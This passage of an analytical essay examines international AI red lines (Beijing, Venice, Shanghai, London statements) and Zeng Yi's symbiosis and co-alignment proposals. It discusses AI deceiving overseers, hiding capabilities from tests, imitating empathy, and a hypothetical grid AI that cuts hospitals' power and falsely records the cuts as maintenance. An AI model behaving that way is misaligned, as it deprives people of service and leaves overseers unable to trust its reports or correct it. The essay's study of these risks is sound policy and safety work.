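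National regulators would also adopt globally aligned requirements. An international audit would judge whether a country's regulations met the common standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. This would put pressure on states as much as on companies, because a developer with a safe model could lose foreign customers if its government had weak rules. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to submit to such an audit soon. The signatories also wanted multilateral institutions to govern the development of AGI and share its benefits, so they evidently expected that development to continue.

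Developers would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, by means such as rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Companies can usually sell software until someone shows that it does harm. This requirement would reverse that burden of proof, and it may be the most demanding part of the text. If nobody can yet demonstrate this for superintelligence, nobody would be allowed to build it yet. Zeng sees no practical way yet to make superintelligence safe enough, so his signature in Beijing seems to commit him to something close to a conditional ban.

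The signatories also called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The scientists at the first IDAIS meeting had asked for the same share in October 2023. This would be a large expense for the companies whose executives signed in Beijing, such as Zhipu AI. The text provides no way to check whether the signatories' own employers spend that share.

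### Later statements and who signed them

IDAIS scientists issued further statements in Venice, Shanghai and London. In autumn 2025 two campaigns, the Global Call for AI Red Lines and the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, also collected signatures from a wider public. The table covers Zeng and Yang Yaodong, the two Beijing signatories who have also written on symbiosis.

| Statement | Main demand | Zeng | Yang |
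|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Venice, September 2024 | Safety cases from developers and international emergency planning | Signed | Signed |
| IDAIS-Shanghai, July 2025 | Alignment, human control and verifiable red lines | Not listed | Not listed |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | International agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Signed | Not among the initial signatories |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
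| IDAIS-London, April 2026 | Joint defence against AI-enabled attacks | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The language of control grew stronger from one statement to the next until late 2025. In Oxfordshire in 2023, the scientists warned in general terms of "uncontrolled frontier AI development". A year later, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they wrote that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist. They also wrote that developers should have to show national authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines. For the most capable models, states could require independent experts to approve a developer's evidence of safety before any further training. In the longer term, an international regime would prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. Zeng and Yang signed the 2024 statement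 less than a year before they published their joint paper on symbiosis.

In Shanghai, the scientists turned from future dangers to present ones. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they stated that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. The deception red line forbids something close to this. The statement's Chinese title explicitly includes human control as an aim, alongside alignment, for the sake of human well-being. The scientists also called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

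Neither Zeng nor Yang is on the Shanghai list, but I don't think the evidence shows that advocates of symbiosis are unwilling to endorse human control so openly. The meeting's partners were two Shanghai institutes, and nobody from BAAI, the partner in Beijing, is on the list either, so the absences may just reflect who attended. One of Zeng's own lecture slides, which links to the IDAIS statement, also includes the rule "No Giving Up of Meaningful and Sufficient Human Control". The Chinese scholars who signed in Shanghai include Yao, Xue Lan, Ya-Qin Zhang and Gao Qiqi of Fudan University.

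Two months later Zeng and his Beijing institute signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its signatories warn that meaningful human control will become harder to exercise in the coming years, and they want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with robust enforcement. Some of the campaign's examples are stricter than the Beijing lines, including a ban on developing any AI that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of it. But the Call endorses no particular line, and its organisers note that their explanations may not match every signatory's views. Zeng therefore committed himself to supporting enforceable red lines soon, but not to that particular ban. In his comment for the campaign he asked for "unity of knowing and acting" from AI as well as from humans, so he treated AI as a party to the rules even there.

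The Global Call for AI Red Lines also drew a wider group of Chinese signatories than the Shanghai statement had. Ya-Qin Zhang, Yao and Xue Lan signed again. Its *Individual Signatories* list adds Huang Tiejun of BAAI, Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua and Jie Tang, founder of the AI company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Huang had signed in Beijing but not in Venice or Shanghai.

The October 2025 statement is the shortest of the five and the most restrictive. Its signatories want a prohibition that stays in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*). Stuart Russell, who signed, said that this was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. If nobody knows how to meet that demand,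 it may differ little from a ban in practice. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures and named Peng Zhang, an AI company executive, as a signatory. He is probably the Zhipu chief who had signed in Beijing. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed too.

It is unclear whether Zeng signed the letter. The announcement doesn't name him. China Daily mentioned the letter when introducing his February 2026 interview, but the published excerpts don't mention him signing it. He might find one of the conditions awkward, because it prohibits superintelligence until it can be built "controllably". He doubts that a conscious superintelligence can be controlled, so the prohibition could last forever.

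The London declaration breaks the trend by focusing mostly on hackers and terrorists who use AI. The risk of losing control of AI itself comes up only near the end, as one of the broader dangers ahead. The declaration's controls are more concrete than earlier ones, but many are controls on people. For example, developers would verify the identity of those who use the most dangerous models, and governments would require synthetic DNA firms to screen their orders. The scientists did not think voluntary promises were enough, so they also wanted a legal compact to set the level of cyber capability at which developers must test a model and delay its release.

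Tsinghua University names Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Bengio and Russell as signatories in London, and does not mention Zeng or Yang. But eleven days after the meeting ended, Zeng and Xue Lan spoke at the Sanders event in Washington, which I-AIIG describes as a joint warning by American and Chinese scholars. The year before, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who signed in Shanghai, had issued a joint statement at the launch of a research network on AI governance (AIR Net, 2025).

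### Are the lines too vague, and could anyone check them?

Critics have found the IDAIS texts imprecise. Futurism, a technology news site, called the Venice statement "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might arise, though it thought the recommendations were probably good. The criticism applies more strongly to the Beijing red lines. An absolute limit should be clear, but the Beijing text uses "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" without numerical thresholds, so a developer under commercial pressure will tend to conclude that its own system complies.

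In Beijing the signatories asked for methods to make the red lines operational before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. In Venice they proposed early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to a line. A developer would need to do only limited testing on a model below these thresholds, but would have to meet much stricter requirements for one above them. The thresholds are sensible because people can agree that a model is getting close to a line without agreeing exactly where the line is.

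The Global Call's organisers add that companies already apply such limits in their own safety policies. They quote OpenAI's commitment to halt further development of models with critical cyberattack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. But a company can rewrite its own policy, which is presumably why the organisers want states to harmonise and strengthen these definitions. Thresholds also work better for some red lines than for others. Testers can measure how much a model helps a novice with a laboratory protocol, or which systems it can break into, but it is much less clear how they would measure whether an AI had gained too much influence.

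Verification is harder. A government that keeps its own developers within the red lines needs some assurance that its rivals are doing the same. The Global Call's organisers point to arms control as a precedent, especially the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 metric tonnes of declared weapons. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which is less encouraging because it has no comparable body and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. AI may be more like the biological case. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile of nerve gas, but they have to infer a model's abilities from its behaviour, and anyone who has the weights can copy the model.

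In Venice the scientists proposed combining independent audits, software records and devices built into AI chips. Together these might let one state check another's claims about its training runs without learning its secrets. The methods were not ready to use, and the scientists were asking for money to develop them.

Even with full access, inspectors would face a problem that chemical weapons don't pose. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model that fails the test may either lack the ability or be hiding it. The Venice signatories conceded that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. They wanted developers to also submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists the design is safe, as engineers do in other fields where failures kill people. Nobody has yet shown how to write one for a machine more intelligent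 than the scientists who would judge it. Under the Beijing rules, the developer would have to solve that problem before going ahead.

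## Red lines as a safeguard in case symbiosis fails

Zeng explains how red lines fit with symbiosis most directly in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, a paper written with Xin Guan, Enmeng Lu and Jinyu Fan. They argue that people should try to make AI good from the inside and also put barriers around it in case that fails. They count Zeng's 2023 symbiosis principles as part of the attempt to make AI good, and red lines as the barriers.

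The paper is undated, but its newest references are from May 2024. Zeng linked to it in slides for a talk he gave online on 30 June 2024, according to OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024), the programme of a public event in Yokohama. He and his co-authors therefore probably finished it in May or June 2024, about three months after he signed the Beijing statement.

A year earlier, Zeng's research centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, had offered a simpler defence of his signatures in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), which appeared six days after the extinction statement. The centre wrote that controlling AI's risks would ensure "steady and healthy development", and that neither the statement nor the open letter calling for a pause aimed to impede AI. This is a strained reading of the letter, which asked laboratories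 to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The defence also shows only that safety is compatible with progress, which most AI companies would accept. The 2024 paper addresses the harder problem of how someone can plan a partnership with advanced AI while presuming that nobody should trust it.

### Constructive and preventive thinking

Zeng and his co-authors divide AI governance into constructive thinking, which guides AI towards benefits, and preventive thinking, which guards against harm. Each has a reactive form, which deals with AI's current effects and has to keep catching up with the technology, and a proactive form, which deals with the long-term effects of much more advanced systems.

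| | Constructive thinking | Preventive thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive, near term | "AI for Good" projects that steer AI towards social progress | Regulations and prohibitions |
| Proactive, long term | Principles for symbiosis, and research on giving AI human values | Red lines against existential risk, with continuous enforcement |

Long-term constructive thinking rests on trust in the development of advanced AI, especially the belief that humans and AI can eventually live in harmony if people work at it. They would need to agree on a vision and principles for the relationship, and then on research that would let AI systems understand and share human values. Someone who thinks this way may come to see AI as a potential partner rather than merely a tool.

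Long-term preventive thinking starts from "a presumption of distrust" in advanced AI. Its supporters set limits before a threat appears, then keep assessing risks and monitoring behaviour to make sure the limits hold. Prevention has to continue for as long as the danger does, unlike constructive thinking, which has a goal that people might one day reach.

The authors think that governments have neglected long-term prevention in particular. In their view, measures such as the EU's AI Act, China's ethics reviews of high-risk research and the American risk management framework mostly address specific harms and may not cover threats to human existence. They also insist that red lines differ from principles for good relations with AI, including Zeng's own.

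### What the principles cannot do

Zeng and colleagues group the symbiosis principles with Asimov's laws of robotics, value alignment and machine ethics because all of them try to shape an AI's inner workings. They cite the researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods, who observed that Asimov's laws assume a robot can make moral decisions. A robot that misjudges what counts as harm can break the law against harming people while trying to obey it. Zeng and colleagues argue that red lines, by contrast, should keep an AI from causing an existential catastrophe even if its internal mechanisms fail.

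A lift works in a similar way. Its control system moves passengers smoothly between floors, and a separate mechanical brake grips the rails if the car falls too fast, whatever the control system is doing. An engineer can design both without being inconsistent, and having the brake doesn't justify a poorly made control system.

This seems to be a good answer to the charge that Zeng's commitments contradict each other, though he also concedes that his own principles may fail. The principles have no means of enforcement and so depend on the machine's willingness to comply, while the red lines are supposed to work even if the machine is unwilling.

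In his July 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council, Zeng gave another reason for a safeguard. As MIRI quotes him, humans "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and finding such reasons may take decades. If superintelligence arrives sooner, people will need the safeguard even if that work is going well.

However, a red line is an outside safeguard only when something other than the AI's own disposition enforces it, such as an inspector who can refuse to approve a release or a switch that the AI cannot reach. On its own, "AI must not deceive its overseers" is a rule for a machine, as Asimov's laws are, and a faulty machine can violate it.

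Other supporters of red lines want developers to build some of them into the AI system's design. An article on the OECD's AI policy site proposes red lines that a system should never cross, even on a user's instructions. For example, a home assistant would never track the neighbours' movements, even if its owner asked. This may work well, but a constraint that developers instil through training is part of the system's inner workings and could fail along with the rest of them. Zeng and his co-authors call for continuous enforcement and suggest learning from nuclear safety and biosafety, but they don't say who would do the enforcing.

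### Three phases of a catastrophe

Zeng signed the five Beijing red lines, and a few months later he and his co-authors criticised them. They wrote that the lines seemed to have been developed in "a somewhat ad hoc manner", without a theory to explain and justify them. They accepted that the statement was an early step, but thought a theory would make the purpose of each line clearer and help people revise the list as the technology changed.

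The criticism is fair, since the Beijing text doesn't explain why it has these five lines and no others. But a joint statement may work better without that explanation, because people who disagree about why deception by AI is dangerous can still agree to forbid it.

The authors limit their own theory to existential risks that AI causes directly, whether through malfunction or malicious use. Building on Nick Bostrom's work, they measure a risk by the share of humanity it affects, the intensity of the harm and the time people would need to recover, and they call it existential if it reaches the maximum on all three. Because they count only direct causes, they exclude a nuclear strike launched by one country out of fear of another's progress in AI, and a halt to AI development that leaves the world unable to cope with climate change. This makes the problem more manageable, though some governments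 may worry more about the nuclear case than about a rogue AI.

According to the authors, a catastrophe that AI causes directly has three phases:

- **Trigger:** something inside the AI, or an outside event or human action, sets off a critical failure.
- **AI failure:** the system departs from its intended purpose and begins to harm people.
- **Escalation:** the harm spreads until it threatens human existence.

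People can intervene in each phase. They can filter out dangerous triggers, monitor the system in real time to contain failures quickly, and add intermediate fail-safes to slow the escalation. The paper calls this last safeguard "hurdling" because it puts obstacles between the failure and its worst effects.

They briefly mention an AI that distributes electricity under rules set by humans, which helps show how the model works. Suppose this system runs a country's grid during a heatwave, and an official under political pressure tells it to minimise the number of customers without power, whatever it takes. That instruction is the trigger, and the grid company could have filtered it out by banning open-ended orders, requiring two people to approve any change to the system's goals and testing new goals on a simulated heatwave.

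Without such a filter, the system cuts off several hospitals and waterworks to keep thousands of homes supplied, because a hospital counts as one customer, just like a flat. When operators reverse the cuts, it starts recording them as maintenance. The AI has now failed in the authors' sense. Meters that the AI cannot alter would reveal the false records, and engineers who had practised running the grid by hand could take over.

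If nobody notices, the failure escalates. Water pumps and telephone masts stop working, making repairs harder to organise, and neighbouring countries that use the same software have the same problem. Safeguards at this stage include hospital generators, an hourly cap on how much supply the software may switch off, and regional grids that can run separately. Equipment that automatically disconnects an overloaded line would also help, as long as the AI couldn't override it.

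None of these measures requires the AI to have good values, which is the main attraction of the approach. But a national blackout, however deadly, would affect a small share of humanity, and the world would recover, so it would not be an existential catastrophe by the authors' own criteria. They say little about how such a failure could grow into one. Most of the paper's detailed scenarios come from six novels, and in one of these, Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, the disaster was a war among humans.

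The model also suits accidents better than gradual change. Governments and companies might hand decisions over to AI one by one for decades, with every system working as intended, until people could no longer take them back. There would be no triggering event to filter out and no obvious moment of failure. The model also fits deliberate misuse poorly. A surveillance system that does exactly what a government ordered hasn't departed from its intended purpose, though one of the authors' red lines forbids some surveillance of this kind.

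### Four lines in place of five

From this analysis, Zeng and colleagues derive four red lines, which they offer as examples and not as a final list:

- **Oversight:** AI must not be able to bypass or mislead human oversight of critical decisions.
- **Mass action:** AI must not help anyone to target large numbers of people without their consent, for example through mass surveillance or manipulation.
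- **Infrastructure:** AI must not change the operating rules of essential systems such as energy, finance, healthcare and the internet unless human operators authorise it.
- **Research:** AI must not independently develop technologies that pose substantial risks to humanity or have no clear benefit for it.

The paper connects three of the lines to the three phases. The ban on helping with mass action filters out dangerous commands, oversight allows people to react quickly to a failure, and the infrastructure line slows the escalation. In the grid example, the infrastructure line would stop the AI from rewriting the rules about who gets electricity first. The paper doesn't derive the research line from any phase. That line may belong with the triggers, but its place in the theory is unclear, so the paper's criticism of the Beijing lines applies to it too.

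The mass-action line is the new one. The paper's example is a person who gains control of every self-driving car and uses them to cause chaos. This line concerns the power that AI could give a person, while the Beijing line on power seeking concerns power that an AI gains for itself. The new line fills a gap, because a ruler could use AI to watch and manipulate a whole population without crossing any of the five Beijing lines, as long as no weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks were involved.

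The proposal is also surprising coming from Beijing, given how much surveillance the Chinese state carries out. But it allows exceptions for actions with society's approval, which could come from individual consent or indirectly from democratic processes. Most governments claim to have such approval, including China's, which calls its system a democracy, so the line would probably restrain criminals and companies more than states. Even very harsh surveillance would be an existential risk only if people had no prospect of ever ending it.

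The authors write that their framework can accommodate all five Beijing lines. This is roughly true, but some of the prohibitions become weaker.

| Beijing line | Where the authors place it | What might no longer be covered |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Oversight | Little: the new line covers any critical decision, so in this respect it is broader |
| Power seeking | Oversight, and partly infrastructure | Influence that an AI gains openly, with the consent of the people in charge |
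| Cyberattacks | Infrastructure | A costly attack on a private company that runs no essential system |
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Research | An AI that copies itself without doing any research |
| Assisting weapon development | Research | Help for a human weapon-maker, since the AI would not be working independently |

Other lines partly fill these gaps. The mass-action line would presumably forbid an AI from helping a terrorist make a biological weapon, and the authors suggest that the infrastructure line could limit how far an AI spreads. But the new list's prohibitions are harder to see at a glance. An engineer could look up directly in the Beijing text whether a model may copy itself to another server, but would have to infer the answer from the four lines.

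The research line also has an odd exception for technologies without a clear benefit to humans. Research on them may go ahead only if it is "crucial for further AI development" and humans supervise every stage. Any company trying to build a stronger model could claim that its work is crucial, so the exception seems to permit some of what the line is supposed to prevent. The line's stated purposes include restricting AI research that benefits only AI and delaying a possible singularity, or runaway growth in AI's abilities.

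The paper acknowledges that all four lines need more work. It calls for definitions of "critical decisions" and notes that an AI on social media could sway enormous numbers of people without breaking any of the internet's operating rules. The theory has therefore not produced more precise limits than the Beijing scientists set without one. Zeng did not treat the four lines as a replacement for the Beijing lines, since that September he signed the Venice statement, which kept them. The paper is more useful for explaining why someone who hopes for symbiosis would want red lines.

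### Red lines for people

Zeng presented similar ideas to a wider audience in his Yokohama talk, "From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI". According to OIST, the forum was open to citizens and students as well as specialists, and Zeng spoke in the same session as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two convenors of IDAIS.

On a slide that links to the red-lines paper, Zeng calls risk prevention "passive" and optimising symbiosis "active", although the paper calls long-term prevention "proactive". By "passive" he probably means that prevention avoids harm without creating anything, not that people should wait for the harm to happen. A later slide seems to label value alignment passive and "moral AI", which has empathy and moral intuitions of its own, active. In the paper, however, value alignment was part of constructive thinking. By the time of the talk, Zeng apparently no longer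 thought that giving an AI human values was ambitious enough.

On one slide of the talk, Zeng warns that AI able to evolve by itself might learn to exploit human limitations, change its goals, or deceive and destroy people before they realised what was happening. On the same slide, he cites his own group's work on evolving neural networks as an example of near-term progress. Those networks are far from dangerous, but they belong to the line of research he is warning about.

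Another slide sets "Human Redlines" beside "AI Redlines", with the rule that nobody should give up meaningful and sufficient human control. This has to be a rule for people, since only they can give up their control. The paper likewise calls for limits on the people and organisations behind AI as well as on the systems.

Zeng doesn't assume that human control is always safe. On the slide, he asks, "Is human control bringing us catastrophe?" and links to *Artificial Escalation*, a fictional film about AI in military command. He also cites a 2018 report about a volunteer in research for the US military who used a brain–computer interface to control several simulated aircraft at once. He puts a question mark after this example, so his point isn't certain. One plausible lesson is that a person can formally be in charge of more machines than they can follow, in which case their control might be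 meaningful in law but still insufficient. The OECD article includes a related prohibition on operating critical infrastructure without human oversight.

Elsewhere in the slides, Zeng says that aligning AI with human values is very challenging but still "relatively easy" compared with getting humans to adapt to the future, because human minds change slowly. He concludes that a symbiotic society needs beneficial humans as well as beneficial AI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes him making a similar point earlier, in 2023, when he said that the biggest bottleneck to coexistence "lies in humans, not AI".

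If he is right, symbiosis could fail even if an AI's inner workings were fine. People might attack a peaceful machine out of fear, or mistreat it until it stopped cooperating. The 2024 paper contains no safeguard against this, because its model of a catastrophe requires the AI to fail. Red lines for humans could provide one, but the only one Zeng formulates on the slide protects human control and doesn't protect AI from humans.

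### Can one programme rest on both trust and distrust?

Zeng and his co-authors trust the long-term effort to develop AI that can live with humans, but they distrust the AI itself as long as its good conduct remains unproven. Their position is mostly consistent because the trust and the distrust apply to different things. A driving instructor can likewise be confident that a class of beginners will become good drivers and still keep a foot near the second brake pedal.

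Trust in a particular person is also rarely complete. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains, people generally trust someone to do a certain thing or to act well in a certain area. Parents may trust a babysitter with their child but not with their bank account. Similarly, humans could trust an AI to read X-rays without letting it change the rules of the power grid.

Business partners do something similar when they write contracts. Two companies that develop a drug together may share their laboratory results freely but agree in their contract who will own the patent if they fall out. They agree at the start because they are on good terms then and might not be later. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) proposed in *Trust and distrust* that the two are separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale, so a relationship can have a lot of both. If this is right,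 the red-lines paper describes a fairly normal partnership, and it makes sense to agree on limits before superintelligence exists.

Distrust can still damage a partnership. In *Swift Trust and Distrust in Strategic Partnering Relationships*, Adler studied teams that negotiated a hypothetical long-term contract. Trust made their dealings less formal and improved the perceived quality of the results, while distrust led the teams to compete. This was a simulation with people, so it is only weak evidence about real companies and weaker still about AI. But Zeng believes that how an advanced AI treats humans will depend partly on how they have treated it, so he has more reason than most people to worry about what a presumption of distrust might teach it.

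A related problem is that continuous supervision can limit trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can reduce their risk by monitoring and constraining someone, but that beyond a certain point, the more they do this, the less they trust the person. Humans who checked everything an AI did might rely on it, as they rely on an alarm clock, without trusting it. The mutual trust that the 2023 principles call for would have to come after this supervision, and might not come at all.

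Checks can sometimes help people build trust. A couple recovering from an affair may agree that the unfaithful partner will be completely open about messages and movements, then relax the arrangement over the following months. Philosophers use the term "therapeutic trust" for cases such as parents lending a teenager the family car in the hope of encouraging responsibility, even though they know the teenager may abuse their trust. The parents can take this risk because they could cope with a damaged car.

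This suggests that humans could combine the two attitudes by taking chances on AI only where they could recover from a mistake, and keeping strict limits elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues don't state such a rule, but it fits their definition of existential risk, in which recovery time is one of the three measures. Trust could then grow in everyday matters while the red lines stay in place.

But they don't explain how an AI could earn looser limits. They write that people should keep interpreting and refining the red lines as AI advances, which could mean making them stricter. The comparison with couples also has a serious weakness. Months of good behaviour are reassuring only if they're hard to fake, and an AI may behave well because it knows people are testing it.

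### Would the safeguard hold against a more capable system?

A lift's brake works partly because a falling lift doesn't try to defeat it. Reactors and most germs, the hazards in the fields that the authors recommend as models, don't try to defeat their safeguards either. The authors acknowledge in their paper that AI is different, and that human oversight will be hard to keep meaningful and scalable (effective even when a system's work is too complex for people to check directly).

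An outer safeguard adds the most protection when it fails for different reasons than the safeguard inside it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 10% chance of having bad values and that its overseers have a 10% chance of failing to contain it. If the two failures are independent, both will happen in 1% of cases. But an AI with bad values has a motive to defeat its overseers. If a very capable one succeeded 80% of the time, the chance of disaster would be 8%, and the outer safeguard would remove only a fifth of the original risk.

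The oversight line is the most vulnerable. The paper calls it the foundation for enforcing the others, so an AI that could deceive its overseers could also hide a breach of the lines on mass action, infrastructure and research. Taken literally, the line forbids an AI even to be able to mislead its overseers. A superintelligence would presumably be better than humans at deception too, so it would almost certainly cross the line unless the overseers had much better tools than they have now. In practice, the line would prohibit superintelligence until people knew how to oversee it, much as the Beijing statement would.

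Some of the hurdles should be more reliable. A hospital generator with no network connection works even if nobody has noticed that the AI is lying. Physical barriers like this can give people time even against a very clever AI, although it might still persuade someone to remove them.

The safeguards are therefore strongest for present-day AI, which Zeng regards as a tool, and weakest for superintelligence, the AI he most hopes will become a partner. Even weak safeguards can stop some failures. They would do harm only if people relied on them too much, for example if a company spent less on understanding a system's goals because it assumed somebody could always switch the system off.

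The 2024 argument explains why an advocate of symbiosis would want red lines, but it doesn't show that red lines would restrain a superintelligence. Zeng and colleagues' 2025 framework relies on both empathy within the AI and external oversight. Until someone shows that this combination works, red lines are most dependable when governments apply them to developers before anyone builds a system that could outwit its overseers.

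## Super co-alignment: oversight from outside and empathy within

Super co-alignment is Zeng's plan for moving from AI that humans control to a society whose values humans and superintelligence work out together. He and his co-authors want developers to oversee AI from outside and to give it empathy, starting before it becomes too powerful to control. Their 2025 paper reports no experiments and relies on two earlier studies by members of the same group for evidence that machines can learn to act on empathy.

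### Why one-way alignment would fail

Most alignment research is meant to make AI follow human intentions. In the standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Zeng and colleagues expect this to fail with superintelligence, because people can't give useful feedback on work they don't understand.

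Some researchers hope that weaker AI systems can help supervise stronger ones. In an experiment the paper cites, GPT-4 recovered much of its full ability when supervised by a model at about the level of GPT-2. Zeng and colleagues doubt that this would work with a superintelligence, which might deceive its weaker supervisors. It might also refuse to learn from them, since it would have no clear reason to keep acting as a "learner".

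They also object to the aim itself. In their view, a superintelligence would be able and willing to improve on human-centred values, so there is "no reasonable logic" for it to keep them. It would ask for rights, such as privacy, dignity and continued existence. Human values change too, so people would gradually move away from the values of a machine that permanently held today's. They conclude that humans and AI will both have to adapt.

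The doubts about supervision are reasonable, but they apply equally to co-alignment. If people can't tell whether a superintelligence follows their values, they can't tell whether it is negotiating honestly over shared ones.

The argument from changing values is weaker, because an AI could keep learning what people want as their values change. The paper describes one such approach, "assistance games", in which the AI stays uncertain about human goals and keeps inferring them from its interactions with people. The authors group it with other methods that rely on human feedback and fixed guidelines, which they think can hardly produce genuine recognition of values.

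A superintelligence also might not want to improve its values. Bostrom has argued that an agent usually has reason to protect its final goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops pursuing them. On this view, a machine that really had human values would try to keep them.

### Automated checks and a final human decision

External oversight would start with automated tests of what a model values in many kinds of situations. Developers would then use other tools to look for the cause of any problem inside the model, so that they could correct it precisely instead of retraining blindly. Humans would still make the final decision.

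Suppose a bank uses an AI to advise customers on loans. Automated tests simulating thousands of borrowers could show that the model plays down fees when customers seem confused. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might show that signs of confusion trigger its sales talk. Developers would retrain the model, repeat the tests and ask the bank's managers whether to put it back into service. The authors want this cycle to continue for as long as people use the AI, because both the AI and human values will change.

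Outside oversight would also supply "inviolable red lines", for example to protect human safety, and set priorities for moral dilemmas. The authors worry that an AI acting on its own standard of justice might not choose what humans would prefer. Unlike the 2024 paper on red lines, this one doesn't list any. It also calls for AI systems that can rebuild safety boundaries as human values evolve, but doesn't explain which boundaries could change and which would be inviolable.

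Automated correction looks more practical now than it did in 2025. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise new training methods to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained for, in long conversational audits and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. But public benchmarks already measured these faults, and the overseers of a superintelligence would also have to find faults that nobody had thought to measure.

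Looking inside models has become more urgent. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more of what it is doing, and Lindsey's team at Anthropic now wants better methods for inspecting internal activity. Zeng and colleagues were right that watching behaviour isn't enough, but the explainable oversight they want is still being developed.

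### From a sense of self to moral judgement

Intrinsic alignment is for situations that overseers don't foresee. An AI that follows rules without understanding them can fail badly when no rule applies, so Zeng and colleagues want AI to understand why helping people matters.

They explain the problem using the ideas of Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty philosopher. In their adaptation of his teaching, an untrained AI contains neither good nor evil, and human data puts both into it. Human feedback is then meant to teach it to know good from evil. But they believe that knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking requires a self. For this they appeal to Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Because present-day AI has no self, they call the attempt to align it through human feedback "very misleading".

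They would build moral judgement in stages:

1. **A sense of self:** the AI perceives its own body, accumulates experience, and learns what it can do and how its actions affect or harm others.
2. **Theory of mind:** it distinguishes others from itself and works out what they think and want by taking their perspective.
3. **Affective empathy:** it shares what others feel as if the feeling were its own.
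4. **Moral judgement:** it develops moral intuitions, then moral reasoning, and behaves well without instructions.

A care robot built this way might learn from its own falls that wet floors are dangerous. It would then realise that a patient hadn't noticed a puddle, feel something like alarm on the patient's behalf and mop the floor before anyone asked.

The appeal to Descartes doesn't support the first stage. He inferred his own existence from his thinking, which doesn't show that a machine needs a sense of self before it can think. The hope that an empathetic AI would follow the golden rule also has a problem. The rule works fairly well among people because they want similar things. A robot that didn't mind losing an arm might conclude that people don't mind either.

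### Why neither part is enough alone

The paper uses theory of mind to explain why AI needs both outside oversight and empathy within. Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant to "deal with" an angry customer. An assistant that understands people will realise that the manager wants it to offer an apology and a refund, not make a threat. But the same understanding could help it predict which records she will check and which excuse she will believe. As this skill improves, the assistant becomes more useful but harder to supervise.

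Affective empathy would give the assistant a motive not to misuse the skill. It wouldn't settle every case, because the customer and the manager may want incompatible things and somebody has to decide whose interests come first. External rules can set such priorities but can't anticipate every trick. The paper therefore proposes combining firm constraints, empathy and real-time human oversight.

This is a good argument for combining outside oversight with inner empathy, but both could fail together. An AI with a strong theory of mind would know how a caring assistant behaves and could imitate one. Interpretability tools might expose the pretence, but researchers would first need to know what real empathy looks like inside a machine, and nobody does yet.

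### Empathy first, shared values later

Under the plan, developers must first teach AI empathy and a sense of self while it "remains controllable". The authors believe that only this early start can keep AI aligned all the way to superintelligence. Humans and AI would design values together only after AI reaches AGI or superintelligence, because the authors think less advanced systems couldn't take part.

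For now, values would still pass in one direction, from humans to machines. This is consistent with the authors' criticism of one-way alignment, which is about superintelligence, but it makes the early period very important, because whoever trains the first systems would influence what a superintelligence later wants from its negotiations with humanity. The paper doesn't say how people would know that an AI was ready to negotiate, or who would speak for humanity.

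The authors also don't promise that the plan will work. They admit that nothing guarantees harmony, and they write that success on one side won't guarantee success overall, while failure on either side means failure for both. If both sides did agree on shared values, they write, a superintelligence would have "good reasons" to live in harmony with people. That is a fairly cautious claim, since having good reasons to do something doesn't guarantee doing it.

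### An agent that shares another's distress

In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (2024, revised November 2025), Zhao, Feng and colleagues tried to build affective empathy into a small simulated agent. Zeng is the paper's corresponding author. The agent is a spiking neural network, whose units exchange brief pulses somewhat as brain cells do. It has about 16,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

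The agent first explores a grid that contains dangers. When it gets into trouble, its "negative emotion" neurons fire and its colour changes from green to red, and the network learns to associate the two. If it later sees another agent turn red, the same neurons fire. This suppresses a reward signal modelled on dopamine. The signal rises again when the other agent's distress ends, so the first agent has an incentive to help.

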